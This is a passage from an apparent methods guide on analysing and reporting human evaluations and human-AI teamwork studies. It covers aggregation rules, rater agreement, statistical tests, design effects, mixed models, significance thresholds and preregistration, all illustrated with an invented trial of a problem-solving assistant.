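| 6 | Without it | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
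| Pool all the answers (micro-average) | 16 of 20, or 80% | 18 of 24, or 75% |
| Average the people's shares (macro-average) | 72% | 75% |
| Count blanks as wrong | 16 of 30, or 53% | 18 of 30, or 60% |

The assistant helps under the first rule and hurts under the other two. Pooling gives person 1 five times as much weight as person 3, who barely took part. If a study's claim is about people, averaging over people is usually better because each person then counts once. Blanks should count as wrong when someone could not solve the problem, but perhaps not when the website crashed.

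Participants in online rating studies often rate different numbers of texts, and one person may rate five while another rates 500. If the second person is strict, a pooled average mostly reflects that person's standards. HEDS includes a question on how researchers combined the raw answers, with macro- and micro-averages as examples.

### When two raters disagree

August and colleagues compared three systems that write definitions of scientific terms. Two raters checked 100 definitions from each system for errors and could look up facts online. August and colleagues reported the results under two rules. Two new raters later repeated the task for ReproNLP 2025. The table gives the percentage of definitions with an error.

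| System | Original, both raters saw an error | Original, at least one did | Repetition, both did | Repetition, at least one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 38 | 57 | 78 |
| GeDi | 33 | 52 | 51 | 78 |
| DExperts | 67 | 86 | 54 | 78 |

In the original study, the systems ranked in the same order whether both raters had to see an error or one was enough, but the gap between them changed. DExperts made errors in four times as many definitions as SVM under the stricter rule, and in just over twice as many under the looser one. In the repetition, the conclusion depended on the rule. SVM was slightly the worst system under the stricter rule, and there was no difference between the systems under the looser one.

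Suppose August and colleagues had published only the looser figures, labelled "definitions with errors", and the second team had used the stricter rule. The second team would have compared its 51% for GeDi with the original 52% and reported a nearly perfect match, even though the two studies differ by at least 18 points when both are scored by the same rule.

Belz and colleagues also had language models mark the same definitions. The three systems came out in the same order as in the original study under both rules, but the models' percentages were closer to the original study's under the stricter rule and closer to the repetition's under the looser one.

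Requiring both raters to see an error makes sense for a claim that the errors are beyond dispute, and accepting either rater's judgment makes sense if missing an error would have serious consequences. The safest course is to publish the results under both rules, as August and colleagues did, along with the number of raters. The number matters because the "at least one rater" rule flags more sound definitions as raters are added. If each rater wrongly objects to 10% of sound definitions, independently of the others, at least one of two raters will object to 19% of them, and at least one of five will object to 41%.

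Ties need a rule as well. In the experiment on pairs of summaries, raters gave the two summaries ranks of 1 and 2, or a 1 each if they were identical. Without ties, the two systems' average ranks add up to 3, and ties lower the sum. The original averages, 1.38 and 1.57, add up to 2.95, as do the second laboratory's, which implies ties in about 5% of the pairs. The first laboratory's add up to 2.60, which implies ties in about 40%. Its raters apparently also gave ties to summaries that were merely similar. That would help explain why the first laboratory's scores were further from the original ones than the second laboratory's, even though the first confirmed the winner and the second reversed the result.

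### Scores that exist only as a picture

Reif and colleagues published their human ratings as bar charts, without the numbers. In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) repeated the ratings for sentences that the systems had rewritten to change their sentiment. They recovered the original scores for comparison by counting pixels in the chart, which was accurate to within about 0.3%.

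| System | Original score, from the chart | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90.29 | 45.81 |
| Unsupervised translation | 86.76 | 73.32 |
| Augmented zero-shot (the new method) | 86.47 | 65.10 |
| Dual RL | 85.29 | 68.24 |
| Human rewriting | 85.29 | 74.81 |
| Zero-shot | 69.71 | 49.44 |

Onderková and colleagues tried to imitate the original conditions closely, but the results differed significantly. The system that simply paraphrased the sentence scored highest in the original study and lowest in the repetition.

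Belz and colleagues consider the effect of the pixel counting negligible because every system's score changed by more than ten points. This is true for CV*, but less so for the order of the systems. All the recovered scores are multiples of about 0.29, so one pixel in the chart was probably worth 0.29 points. If so, unsupervised translation is ahead of the new method by a single pixel, and Dual RL ties with the human rewriting because their bars are equally tall. The repetition officially kept six of the 15 pairs of systems in their original order, but with the true scores the number could be five, six or seven.

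A chart also makes it hard to recover anything besides the averages. The error bars in this one show the standard error, which is the standard deviation (how widely the ratings spread) divided by the square root of the number of observations. Reif and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 sentences per system and style. If an error bar is 2 points long, the standard deviation is 24 if they counted all 150 ratings but 14 if they first averaged the three ratings of each sentence, and readers can't tell from the bar which they did.

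The number of ratings is unclear. Reif and colleagues describe six outputs for each of four styles, with 50 sentences and three raters. That makes 3,600 ratings, but they report 3,000. Their total would be right if two of the four styles had only four outputs each. A table with one row per style and system would have made the count clear.

For the invented trial, the table is short:

| Condition | People | Problems per person | Mean score | Standard deviation |
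|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 71 | 10 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Without it | 69 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Charts are still worth including because they show how scores are distributed, which a mean does not. An average of 7 could come from a group in which most people solved about seven problems, or from one in which half solved all ten and the other half solved four. A paper should report the numbers as well as the chart.

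### Whether the answers hang together

If a questionnaire has several questions about the same construct, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers rise and fall together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of questions, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If people who agree with one question tend to agree with the rest, the total varies more and alpha rises toward 1. For example, if four questions about trust each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, the total has a variance of 8.8, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.8) = 0.73. Researchers often treat anything above 0.7 as acceptable.

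A high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure a single thing. Suppose a questionnaire has six questions on whether the assistant is accurate and six on whether it is pleasant. Answers correlate at 0.6 within each set and not at all between the sets. If each question has a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 48, and alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 12/48) = 0.82. That is higher than for the four trust questions, even though this questionnaire mixes two unrelated opinions. Adding questions of the same quality also raises alpha. With 12 questions that all correlate at 0.4, it would be 0.89. Alpha also can't show that the questions measure trust rather than, say, politeness towards the researchers.

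Raters who judge the same items call for a measure of agreement. Fleiss' kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average agreement over all items. For one item, agreement is the share of rater pairs who chose the same category. It equals the sum of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) over the categories, divided by n(n − 1), where n is the number of raters and nⱼ is the number who chose category j. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the sum of pⱼ² over the categories, where pⱼ is the share of all ratings in category j.

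The published percentages for the scientific definitions are enough to calculate kappa. In the original study, both raters saw an error in 116 of the 300 definitions, only one rater did in 60, and neither did in 124.

1. The raters agreed on 116 + 124 = 240 definitions, so P = 0.80.
2. They gave 600 ratings, of which 2 × 116 + 60 = 292 were "error". That is 48.7%, which leaves 51.3% for "no error".
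3. Chance agreement is 0.487² + 0.513² = 0.50.
4. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

The same calculation for the repetition gives 76% agreement and a kappa of 0.47, which is somewhat lower. Yet the first two raters agreed on an error in 16% of SVM's definitions, and the second two did so in 57%. Kappa measures agreement among the people who took part. It doesn't show whether two other people would give similar ratings, or whether the raters were right, since they may share a misunderstanding.

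Kappa also depends on how common each category is. The original raters agreed on 81% of definitions for both GeDi and DExperts, but kappa is 0.61 for GeDi and 0.47 for DExperts. Most of DExperts' definitions had errors, so two raters could often have agreed just by ticking "error" nearly every time. A report should give the raw agreement and the share of ratings in each category beside kappa. Fleiss' kappa is also a poor fit for scales, because it treats a 4 and a 5 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can account for these distances.

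Raters can disagree without being careless. People differ in how funny or polite they find a sentence, and forcing them to agree would remove the differences that a study of opinions is meant to measure. In such studies, it helps to check whether each rater is consistent by showing some items twice. The latest version of HEDS added questions on this. Whichever measure researchers choose, they should calculate it before discarding any ratings, because discarding unusual ratings raises agreement by itself.

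### People alone, AI alone and both together

Rong and colleagues describe the aim of human-AI teamwork as better decisions than either people or the AI would make alone. Testing this requires scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Many studies have reason to collect only two of these. Researchers who want to know whether an assistant is useful compare people with and without it, and developers compare their model with people.

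In the invented trial, the 20 test runs of each problem provide the assistant's own score, 160 right answers out of 200:

| Who solved the problems | Average out of 10 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 6.0 |
| People with the assistant | 7.0 |
| The assistant alone | 8.0 |

The first two rows support the claim that the assistant helps people. The third row shows that people with the assistant did worse than the assistant alone. A school that wants its students to solve more problems would care about the first result, while a company deciding whether someone should check the assistant's work would care about the second. Without the scores of people alone, readers would see 7.0 against 8.0 and might conclude that people only lower the assistant's score, although the same people solved one more problem with help than without it.

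The three scores are comparable only if they come from the same problems and the same marking rule, so a developer's benchmark score can't replace the assistant's score on these ten problems. The researchers should also explain how they tested the assistant alone. For example, a script may have pasted in the text of each problem and marked the first reply. If they chose the problems because the assistant often gets them wrong, they should say so, because this lowers its score and makes the team look better by comparison.

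Some measures don't allow a fair comparison between a human-AI team and the AI alone. In the studies of human-AI teams that Rong and colleagues surveyed, the most common measure was the percentage of correct decisions, which works for both people and AI. Paleja and colleagues measured how long people took to finish the task. An AI system may need only seconds, so a team will almost certainly be slower than the AI alone, even if the team does better work.

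Averages over all ten problems can also hide how much a team could gain. Suppose the assistant always solves eight of the problems and always fails problems four and nine, each of which 70% of people solve alone. A team that used the assistant's answers for the eight and the person's for the other two would average 8 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 9.4. If the assistant instead failed each problem 20% of the time, its average would still be 8, but people would have to spot its mistakes one by one. A supplement should therefore give people's scores for each problem as well as the assistant's.

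Missing figures also limit meta-analyses, which need a mean, a standard deviation and a number of people for every condition. Bagchi and colleagues cite one on human-robot interaction that could use only 26 of 121 relevant papers. A meta-analysis of whether teams beat both people and AI would probably exclude even more, because it needs papers that report scores for people alone, AI alone and the team. If 70% of papers on teams reported the score of people alone and, independently, 70% reported the score of the AI alone, only 49% would report both. Researchers who can't afford a condition without AI should at least publish the AI's score on the same items, since running the system again costs little while it is still available.

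## Which statistical tests were run, and what to report from them

Two groups of about 70 people almost never have the same average, even if the assistant has no effect, because one group usually gets a few more good solvers by chance. The researchers in the invented trial therefore have to show that chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one they found, one problem out of ten. Readers can judge the statistical test only if they know which test it was, what data went into it and what the result was.

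### Why "we ran an ANOVA" is not enough

ANOVA is a family of tests. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers that analysed ratings or similar answers, all from the 2024 edition of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. They counted 131 ANOVAs of six kinds, including 17 that compared separate groups, 37 that compared repeated measurements of the same people, and 60 that ran on data the researchers had first converted to ranks. In another 39 cases, researchers reported a follow-up comparison without naming the test.

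Reporting only "a t-test" leaves out which variant was run, and the variant can decide the result. Suppose 70 people work both with and without the assistant and solve, on average, half a problem more with it. The standard deviation is 2 problems in each condition, and people's two scores correlate at 0.5. A paired t-test, which compares each person with themselves, gives p = 0.04. An independent-samples t-test, which treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different people, gives p = 0.14.

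A report should state all of the following for its main test:

| What to state | Entry for the invented trial | Problem if the report omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Test and variant | Independent-samples t-test with equal variances | Readers can't tell whether the test fits the design |
| Variables | Outcome: problems solved, 0 to 10. Predictor: assigned condition | The outcome could be speed, or a score that leaves out blanks |
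| Unit of analysis | One score per person | The test may have counted every answer as a separate person |
| One-sided or two-sided | Two-sided | A one-sided test halves the p-value when the gap goes the expected way |
| Assumptions, and how the researchers checked them | Standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.0; histograms in the supplement | The test may not suit the data |
| Software | R 4.5.2 | Programs differ in their defaults, and R's t-test does not assume equal variances unless the user asks for it |
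| Statistic and degrees of freedom | t(138) = 2.96 | Nobody can recompute the p-value |
| Exact p-value | 0.004 | "p < 0.05" covers both 0.049 and 0.00001 |
| Effect size | 1.0 problem; d = 0.5 | A tiny benefit can look impressive |
| Confidence interval | 0.3 to 1.7 problems | Readers can't see how uncertain the benefit is |

*Misuse, Misreporting, Misinterpretation of Statistical Methods in Usable Privacy and Security Papers* (Tang, Bauer and Christin, 2025) reviews 121 papers with significance tests, drawn from ten editions of one conference. Of these, 58% lacked information readers would need to verify a claim, often because the authors had not named the test precisely.

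The statistic and its degrees of freedom together determine the p-value, so readers can check it. If the invented paper printed t(138) = 2.96 and p = 0.04, a reader could recompute p and find that it should be 0.004. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) used software to run this check on 1,775 tests from 114 user studies. It classed a study as incomplete only if none of its p-values came with enough detail to recompute, and half of the studies were still incomplete.

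*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. Almost half of the studies reported no statistical analysis.

### The invented trial's main result

The researchers need only the two averages (7.0 and 6.0), the two standard deviations (both 2.0) and the two group sizes (71 and 69):

1. The difference between the averages is 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0 problem.
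2. The standard error of that difference is 2.0 × √(1/71 + 1/69) = 0.34.
3. The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, 2.96 before rounding.
4. The degrees of freedom are the number of people minus the two averages that the researchers had to estimate, so 71 + 69 − 2 = 138. Reports write them in brackets after the t.
5. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the assistant made no difference. Here it is about 0.004.
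6. The 95% confidence interval is 1.0 ± 1.98 × 0.34, or 0.33 to 1.67 problems. The multiplier 1.98 comes from the t distribution with 138 degrees of freedom.
7. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5.

The averages are 0.70 and 0.60 as shares of the ten problems, and the interval for their difference runs from 0.03 to 0.17. A d of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen person with the assistant will score higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

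Most papers give these numbers in the wrong order, with the p-value first. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends giving the effect in natural units, then as a percentage if that helps, then the interval, then the circumstances in which the claim holds, and the test last. The invented result would read:

> People with the assistant solved an average of 7.0 of the ten problems, and people without it solved 6.0, a difference of 1.0 problem (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7; 17% more; d = 0.50). This result applies to American panel members solving these ten word problems. We compared the groups in R 4.5.2 with a two-sided independent-samples t-test, using one score per person and assuming equal variances, t(138) = 2.96, p = 0.004. Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances, also gave p = 0.004.

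Whether d = 0.5 is a large effect depends on the comparison. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) used CHI papers published from 2019 to 2023 to derive thresholds of 0.22, 0.44 and 1.09 for between-subject studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found an average benefit of 0.53 over people working alone, so the invented assistant's effect is about average.

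Both benchmarks are probably too high. Journals and conferences publish significant results more readily, and small studies reach significance only when the observed effect is large. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this bias in their own data. The studies they pooled also differed enormously from one another, so an average of 0.53 is a poor guide to the effect of any particular assistant. A standardised effect also can't show whether the benefit is worth having, so a teacher would learn more from a raw result, such as one more problem solved out of ten, than from 0.5.

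Many papers leave out effect sizes. Ortloff and colleagues used a language model to extract statistics from 1,692 CHI papers and got usable effect sizes from only 599. The true share is higher, because the model missed about a third of the values in a test on 25 papers. But when they read 57 papers themselves, only 30 gave a standardised effect size for at least one test. For about a fifth of the effects in the larger set, they couldn't tell whether the study was within-subject or between-subject, partly because authors had written only "t-test".

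A paper should report the interval around the difference between groups, because readers may take overlap between the groups' separate intervals to mean that the groups don't differ. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) found this mistake in a published paper. Suppose the assistant group had averaged 6.8 instead of 7.0. Its interval would be 6.3 to 7.3 and the other group's 5.5 to 6.5. These overlap, but the t-test gives p = 0.02.

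A non-significant result needs an interval even more. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial of how AI coding assistants affect software maintainability, rightly treats its non-significant results as evidence against large effects only, and as inconclusive about small or moderate ones.

### Ten answers from one person

A common mistake would be to run the test on all 1,400 answers instead of the 140 scores. The groups would then have 710 observations (70% correct) and 690 observations (60% correct). The standard error of the difference would fall from 0.034 to 0.025, and p from 0.004 to about 0.0001, even though the data are the same.

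The calculation goes wrong because answers from the same person resemble each other. Somebody who solves problem one is more likely than average to solve problem two, so the second answer is partly predictable from the first. To derive the size of the error, let v be the variance of a single answer, m the number of answers per person, and ρ (rho) the correlation between two answers from the same person in the same condition.

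1. If the answers were independent, the variance of a person's average would be v/m.
2. The variance of a sum also includes a covariance for every ordered pair of answers. There are m(m − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρv.
3. The sum therefore has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, and dividing by m² gives the variance of the average: v/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. In the invented trial, the average variance of a right-or-wrong answer is 0.225, so if answers were independent, people's shares of right answers would have a variance of 0.0225. The actual variance of those shares is 0.20² = 0.04. The design effect is therefore 0.04 / 0.0225 = 1.78, which makes ρ about 0.086. The 1,400 answers carry as much information as about 790 independent ones.

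Even a correlation as small as 0.086 has an effect that grows with the number of answers. The last column shows how often a test on single answers would find a "significant" difference if the assistant had no effect. This rate should be 5%.

| Answers per person | ρ | Design effect | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.086 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.086 | 5.2 | 39% |
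| 50 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 62% |

Tang and colleagues found that 23% of the papers they read used tests that did not properly account for this kind of dependence, which they call the most serious problem in their audit.

Participants may not be independent of each other either. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a trial whose participants work in teams and share tips. If researchers gave the assistant to whole classes of 25 and scores within a class correlated at 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4. The formula applies only when everyone in the cluster, or every answer from the person, falls in the same condition. In a within-subject study, ignoring the link between a person's scores usually makes the evidence look weaker instead, as the paired t-test showed.

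For the invented trial the remedy is simple: add up each person's answers and test the 140 scores.

### A model with people and problems in it

One score per person stops being enough when people answer different numbers of problems, or when researchers want to know whether the result depends on which problems they chose. A mixed model (short for mixed-effects regression) keeps every answer and includes terms for what the answers share. For right-or-wrong answers, the model is:

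log-odds that person i solves problem j = β₀ + β₁ × AIᵢ + uᵢ + wⱼ

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. β₀ is the log-odds for a typical person without the assistant on a typical problem. AIᵢ is 1 if person i had the assistant and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the benefit of the assistant, in log-odds. uᵢ is how much better or worse person i is than the typical person, and wⱼ is how much easier or harder problem j is than the typical problem. The model assumes that uᵢ and wⱼ are each normally distributed around zero, and it estimates the spread of each.

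*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses this structure, with a term for each participant and each item, to analyse how accurately people classified things with AI support. Its footnote on why is clear enough to copy, because it explains in one sentence that responses from the same person, or to the same item, are correlated.

A report should convert the model's estimate back to problems solved, because odds ratios are easy to misread. The odds of a correct answer are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 with the assistant and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 without it. The odds ratio is therefore 1.56, which corresponds to a β₁ of 0.44. (The model's own estimate would be slightly larger, because it compares people of equal ability instead of whole groups.) Readers may take 1.56 to mean 56% more correct answers, when people with the assistant gave only 17% more.

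The model above also assumes that the assistant helps equally on every problem, but an assistant that always gets problem nine wrong will hardly help there. Researchers can allow for this by adding a term vⱼ × AIᵢ, where vⱼ is the extra benefit on problem j, and doing so can change the conclusion. Suppose the benefit averages 0.10 and has a standard deviation of 0.20 across problems. With only ten problems, the choice of problems alone contributes a standard error of 0.20/√10 = 0.063. Combined with the 0.034 from the choice of people, the total is 0.072, and the interval becomes roughly −0.04 to 0.24. Researchers could still conclude that the assistant helps people like these on these ten problems, but not that it helps on word problems in general. Recruiting more people would barely narrow the interval, so they would need to add more problems.

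Mixed models involve more choices than a t-test, so there is more to report. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) is a good example of how to report most of them. Its 66 participants each solved five puzzles, and data were missing for one attempt, leaving 329 observations. The paper names the predictors (condition and puzzle difficulty), the adjustment for each person's score on two earlier puzzles, the term for participants, the software packages, the check of the model's errors and the exact type of significance test.

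Researchers should also report how they coded their variables. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), four terms became significant only after the researchers centred the predictors, which means subtracting each predictor's average from its values. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If a model lets the assistant's benefit vary with years of experience, β₁ is the benefit for someone with zero years. After centring, it is the benefit for someone with average experience. A reader who doesn't know the coding can't tell which of these benefits the p-value refers to.

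### Several outcomes and several subgroups

When there is no real effect, a test at the 0.05 threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time, and ten independent tests give at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Kelly and colleagues describe a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups. Testing every outcome in every subgroup would take 48 tests. If the AI has no effect, the researchers should still expect two or three significant results.

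The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict and protects equally well against false positives. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial also tested nine other outcomes, such as speed, confidence and blank answers, and got p-values of 0.003, 0.006, 0.02 and six above 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/9 = 0.0056, so only 0.003 passes. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 = 0.0063, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.003 and 0.006 both pass, and 0.02 fails because it is above 0.05/7 = 0.0071.

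Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of participants a study needs. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) planned four tests, so it lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125 and calculated that it needed 244 people across four conditions. At 0.05, it would have needed 180.

Some researchers choose not to correct for multiple tests. *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024) keeps the threshold at 0.05 and accepts a 37% chance of at least one false positive, which matches nine independent tests, because a stricter threshold would have missed too many real effects. *Two Approaches for Programming Education in the Domain of Graphics* (2025) also skips corrections and gives an effect size beside every p-value, so that readers can weigh them together. Skipping corrections is defensible if the paper reports every test, because readers can then easily apply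 Holm's method themselves, which they can't do properly when some tests are missing.

A single main outcome that the researchers named in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many other things they measured. They should label every other test exploratory, say how many of these they ran, and describe the findings as ideas for a later study.

An effect can be statistically significant in one subgroup and not in another without good evidence that the two effects differ. Suppose the assistant adds 1.2 problems for beginners (p = 0.015) and 0.8 for experienced chatbot users (p = 0.10). The difference between the two benefits is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.68, which gives p = 0.55, so these results don't show that only beginners benefit. Kelly and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the difference itself, which statisticians call an interaction.

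Interaction findings often fail to replicate, even when researchers test them properly. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) cites a review of organisational behaviour studies in which eight of 41 interaction findings replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other findings. This is probably partly because interaction tests need far more participants.

### Are ratings numbers?

When people rate their trust from 1 to 7, the ratings are in order, but the step from 6 to 7 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. A t-test or an ordinary ANOVA treats the steps as equal, and researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether that is acceptable.

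The argument against treating ratings as evenly spaced is that the conclusion can depend on the numbers printed on the form. Suppose ten people all rate assistant A at 4 out of 5, while six people rate assistant B at 5 and four rate it at 2. A has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.8. But if people reserve the top rating for something exceptional, so that the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the others, a 5 should count as 6. B then has the higher average, 4.4 against 4.0, although nobody's answers have changed. Syiem and Velloso cite work showing that assuming even spacing can produce false positives and false negatives, and can put groups in the wrong order.

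Defenders of t-tests on ratings say that the objections rarely matter in practice. *Two Approaches for Programming Education in the Domain of Graphics* uses t-tests on seven-point ratings and cites simulations in which more points on the scale bring the answers closer to a normal distribution. It also cites evidence that the t-test and its rank-based alternative, the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, have similar power for almost all distributions. Averages of several questions are easier to defend than single questions. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers still disagree about averaged scales, but most agree that single questions should not go into such tests.

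Practice doesn't follow that agreement. *Four Years in Review* (2020) reviewed human-robot interaction papers and found that about 21% of those with rating data ran such tests on single questions without checking for skew or stating their assumptions. In the CHI papers, 319 of 527 named tests assumed equal steps between rating points, including 154 "non-parametric" tests, which many researchers choose in order to avoid that assumption. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for instance, relies on it because the test subtracts paired ratings and then ranks the differences.

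Syiem and Velloso recommend a model built for ordered answers, the cumulative link model. It assumes that people have an underlying feeling on a continuous scale and tick a higher box whenever the feeling passes the next cutpoint:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − β × AI)

Here τₖ (tau) is the cutpoint between ratings k and k + 1, and β is how far the AI condition shifts the feeling, in standard deviations. AI is 1 or 0 as before, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If 10% of people in the comparison group tick 1 and 15% tick 2, the first two cutpoints are −1.28 and −0.67, because 10% and 25% of a normal distribution lie below those values. If the AI condition shifts the feeling up by half a standard deviation, the model predicts that only 4% will tick 1 and 8% will tick 2. The cutpoints can fall anywhere, so the steps between ratings need not be equal. If each person gives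 several ratings, the model needs a term for people, as before.

The model has its own assumptions, including that the AI shifts everyone's feelings without making them more or less varied. It is also harder to explain than an average, and only ten analyses in the CHI sample used it. The simplest safeguard is to publish how many people chose each answer in each condition, so that readers who would prefer a different test can run it themselves.

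This is mostly not an issue in the invented trial, because the number of problems solved is a real count. But it becomes one if the researchers claim that the score measures *skill*, since going from 9 to 10 may take more skill than going from 5 to 6.

### Whether p below 0.05 is strict enough

Kelly and colleagues want new causal claims about AI to meet a significance threshold of 0.005, because the field is young, researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and early findings set precedents and influence deployment decisions. When the AI has no effect, the stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. They would allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

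How much this helps depends on how many of the tested claims are true. Take 2,000 trials, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 0.05 threshold:

| Claims that are true | Threshold | Real effects found | False positives | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 160 | 90 | 36% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 800 | 50 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.005 | 500 | 5 | 1% |

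If most claims are unlikely to be true, the stricter threshold of 0.005 makes an unreliable literature fairly reliable. If half of them are true, it removes 45 false findings but loses 300 real ones. The average benefit that Vaccaro and colleagues report suggests that "AI helps people do this task" is now often true. A claim that one style of explanation beats another is less likely to be true, so the case for 0.005 is stronger there.

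Researchers who use a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 can keep the same chance of detecting a real effect by recruiting about 70% more people, which means 107 instead of 63 per group for d = 0.5. Many teams can't, particularly if they need experts. The invented trial had an 84% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.5 at 0.05 but only 56% at 0.005. In some trials, missing a real effect is also more dangerous than a false positive. If a study tests whether a chatbot helps people make a weapon, p = 0.02 should not reassure anybody, even though it doesn't meet the stricter threshold. The exceptions that Kelly and colleagues suggest don't cover this case.

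A stricter threshold, such as 0.005, can still turn a small change in the evidence into a different result. The invented trial passes with p = 0.004. If the two people excluded for pasting text had each solved nine problems, including them would shrink the gap from 1.0 to 0.92 and raise p to about 0.008, so the trial would fail.

This is why other researchers would drop thresholds and report estimates with intervals. *Bad Stats* (Dragicevic, 2014), a web page that collects arguments for this view, quotes Ron Wasserstein of the American Statistical Association: "Evidence is thought of as being continuous rather than some sort of dichotomy." *Reforming Statistics* (Greenland, 2026) gives the example of a study of autism and an exposure before birth. The p-value for the hypothesis of no effect was 0.0505, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Every increase in risk from 1% to 158% fitted the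 data better than no increase, yet the paper and the press concluded that the exposure "was not associated" with autism.

Besançon and Dragicevic (2019), in *The Continued Prevalence of Dichotomous Inferences at CHI*, analysed nine years of CHI papers and saw no sign that researchers had stopped sorting results into significant and non-significant, despite arguments against doing so.

Intervals alone don't remove the difficulty. Many readers only check whether the interval includes zero, which is the 0.05 test again. Any mistake in the analysis also affects the interval. If the invented trial's researchers had treated the 1,400 answers as independent, they would have published an interval of 0.05 to 0.15 instead of 0.03 to 0.17, making the estimate look more precise than it was. Someone also still has to make a yes-or-no decision about buying the assistant.

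Kelly and colleagues combine the two approaches. They describe p-values as continuous evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", but still set a threshold, which is a little inconsistent. Their more useful advice is to state, before seeing the data, the smallest benefit that would matter in practice. Suppose a school had decided that the assistant was worth its price only if it raised scores by at least half a problem out of ten. The interval of 0.33 to 1.67 excludes zero but includes 0.5, so the trial gives good evidence that the assistant helps but doesn't settle whether it helps enough to be worth the price.

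## Registering the plan and sharing data and code

A school that decides only after the trial how large a benefit would justify the price can pick a figure that the result already meets. Researchers who choose an exclusion rule or a statistical test after seeing the data can likewise pick one that gives the result they want. Preregistration is a public, dated record of the hypotheses, design and analysis that researchers write before collecting data. It lets readers see which decisions came first. Sharing the data and code lets readers check how much the later decisions affect the results.

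### What to fix before the first participant arrives

The registration site AsPredicted has a short form for experiments with people, which van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, explain field by field (NLP, or natural language processing, is another name for language technology). For the invented trial, the researchers might have filled it in like this:

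| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data so far | Only a pilot, whose participants may not take part again |
| Hypothesis | People with the assistant solve more problems than people without it |
| Main outcome | Number of the ten problems on which the typed number matches the answer key; a blank counts as wrong |
| Conditions | With the assistant or without it, 75 people each |
| Analysis | Two-sided independent-samples t-test, one score per person |
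| Exclusions | Anyone who fails both attention checks; anyone in the unaided condition who copies a problem and pastes at least ten words from outside the study page |
| Sample size | Recruitment ends with the 150th person or on 16 March, whichever comes first; no tests before then |
| Anything else | Trust ratings and reliance on the assistant are exploratory |

The sample size entry ends with the stopping rule. Suppose the assistant has no effect, and the researchers run their test after 50, 100 and 150 people and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. They would report an effect about 11% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single test.

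Kelly and colleagues would also have the plan list the ways the trial might fail, such as people ignoring the assistant, and how the researchers would detect each one. This makes a null result much easier to interpret.

Plans tend to be vague about data cleaning. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams reran the analyses of 64 articles published in a leading psychology journal in 2024 and 2025. Of the 67 team reports, 50 covered preregistered work. More than 90% of those plans specified the hypotheses, main outcome, sample size, statistical model and exclusion criteria. Fewer than half described how the researchers would clean the data, and fewer than 10% included a correction for multiple tests. The invented plan has a similar gap because it has no rule for people who withdraw.

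### Where to lodge the plan, and how to report departures

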